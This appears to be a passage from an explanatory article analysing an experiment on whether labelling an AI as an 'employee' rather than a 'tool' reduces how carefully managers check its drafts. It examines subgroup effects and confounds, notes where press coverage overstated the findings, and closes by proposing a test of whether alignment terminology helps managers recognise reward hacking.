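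- 261 managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents.
- 274 read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them.
- 278 read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

The main measure of checking was the F1 score, which combines *recall* (the share of errors a manager found) and *precision* (the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors). A manager who raises 12 flags and finds eight of 20 errors has a recall of 0.40, precision of 0.67 and F1 score of 0.50. These measures cover the 713 managers who submitted reviews.

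In the whole sample, the AI employee label had no significant effect on any main outcome. The large effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart. In the table, "change" means the AI employee group compared with the AI tool group.

| Outcome | All managers: tool group | Change | Managers with AI on the chart: tool group | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
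| Errors found (recall) | 41% | −0.3 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| F1 score | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Requested another reviewer at a possible cost | 46% | +2.2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 59% | −1.5 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 14% | +3.1 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

The figures of 9 and 8 points therefore describe this subgroup, not 1,200 managers. The 18% figure doesn't appear in the working paper. The nearest figure is the roughly 19% fall in recall (7.1 points from 37%). The paper itself reports a 16% fall in the F1 score.

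For managers in general, the results largely rule out a fall in recall as large as the headline 18%. That would be a drop of about 7 points from the tool group's 41%, but the 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from roughly −4 to +4 points.

### How firm the subgroup result is

If 23% of the managers in the experiment had AI agents on their charts, as in the survey, the subgroup had around 190 people, or about 60 for each label, so its estimates are rough. The label's effect on recall was 8.6 points lower for these managers than for the others, with a margin of error of about 7.6 points. The difference in how much responsibility managers assigned to themselves was 9.8 points, with a margin of 10.3, so it could be zero. The rise in requests for another reviewer is more certain, at 25 points with a margin of 17.

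Researchers who compare enough subgroups will eventually find a difference by chance, so it matters whether they planned this comparison in advance. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three labels and the main outcomes but doesn't mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan isn't public. Wiles and colleagues do have a theoretical reason for the comparison, because "AI employee" may be empty talk in most firms but credible in those that have given AI a formal place.

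They also checked whether something else about these managers explained the pattern. It did not reappear when they split the sample by daily AI use, by whether the firm was in technology, or by company size, which makes those three explanations less likely. But firms were not randomly assigned to put AI on their charts, and those that did may differ in other ways.

The introductions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group had only recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves. ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and had done the drafting. Someone might check a new tool more carefully than a colleague of six months, regardless of the labels. A stricter test would give the tool and the AI employee the same history.

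Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers checking a draft see it as their own work if the AI is called a tool and as someone else's if it is called an employee, as in delegation theory. One manager they interviewed said of an AI mistake that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that another works at an organisation where people ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake, but nobody can discipline Kevin. This is close to the mismatch between control and accountability that concerned Grote and colleagues, since the manager can still correct the work but feels less responsible for it.

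The requests for another reviewer can be interpreted in more than one way. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles describes the managers as "kicking it down the road", which may be right. But the experiment rewarded managers who asked for help after finding fewer than half of the errors, and penalised those who asked after finding more. Among managers with AI on the chart, the AI employee label raised the share who made the right choice by about 17 points. Most of them may have needed help, since even the tool group in these firms found only 37% of the errors on average. In a real company, a second reviewer might catch what the first one missed, though this would take extra work.

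The researchers call this measure "escalation decision alignment", meaning that a manager's decision to ask for help matches how well the manager did. This is another sense of "alignment", unrelated to an AI system's goals.

### What the press reported, and what the label can't tell us

Krass, writing for an MIT research initiative, explained that the differences were generally insignificant outside the subgroup. HCAMag, a human resources magazine, reported the same limit when covering a July version of the paper. But *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, presented the effects as true of everyone who reviewed the AI employee's work.

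The *Fortune* article also says that participants in that group were more worried about AI replacing them. The March working paper found no such effect in the experiment. In the survey, managers whose leaders called AI a teammate or employee did report more concern about their jobs, but this correlation doesn't show that the leaders' words caused the concern.

Wiles and colleagues recommend that every AI agent have a named person who answers for its work, and that companies set minimum standards for review. This advice is reasonable even if the subgroup result turns out to be weaker, because a firm doesn't need proof that a job title makes managers careless before it decides who has to check the invoices.

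The experiment tests a label for AI, though, not alignment terms. The managers had to find planted mistakes in documents, not decide whether a system was pursuing the wrong objective. The results can't show whether a manager who reads about "misalignment" checks more carefully than one who reads about "errors", or whether either would recognise reward hacking.

A similar experiment could test that by giving one group of managers Forrester's business definition and another the IBM page's description of the boat race. Both groups would then see the lender's accounts, with first-year income rising and whole-loan profit falling. Each manager would have a fixed budget and choose between buying more data and changing the score. If the two groups chose equally well, the difference between the definitions would matter less in practice than their wording suggests.
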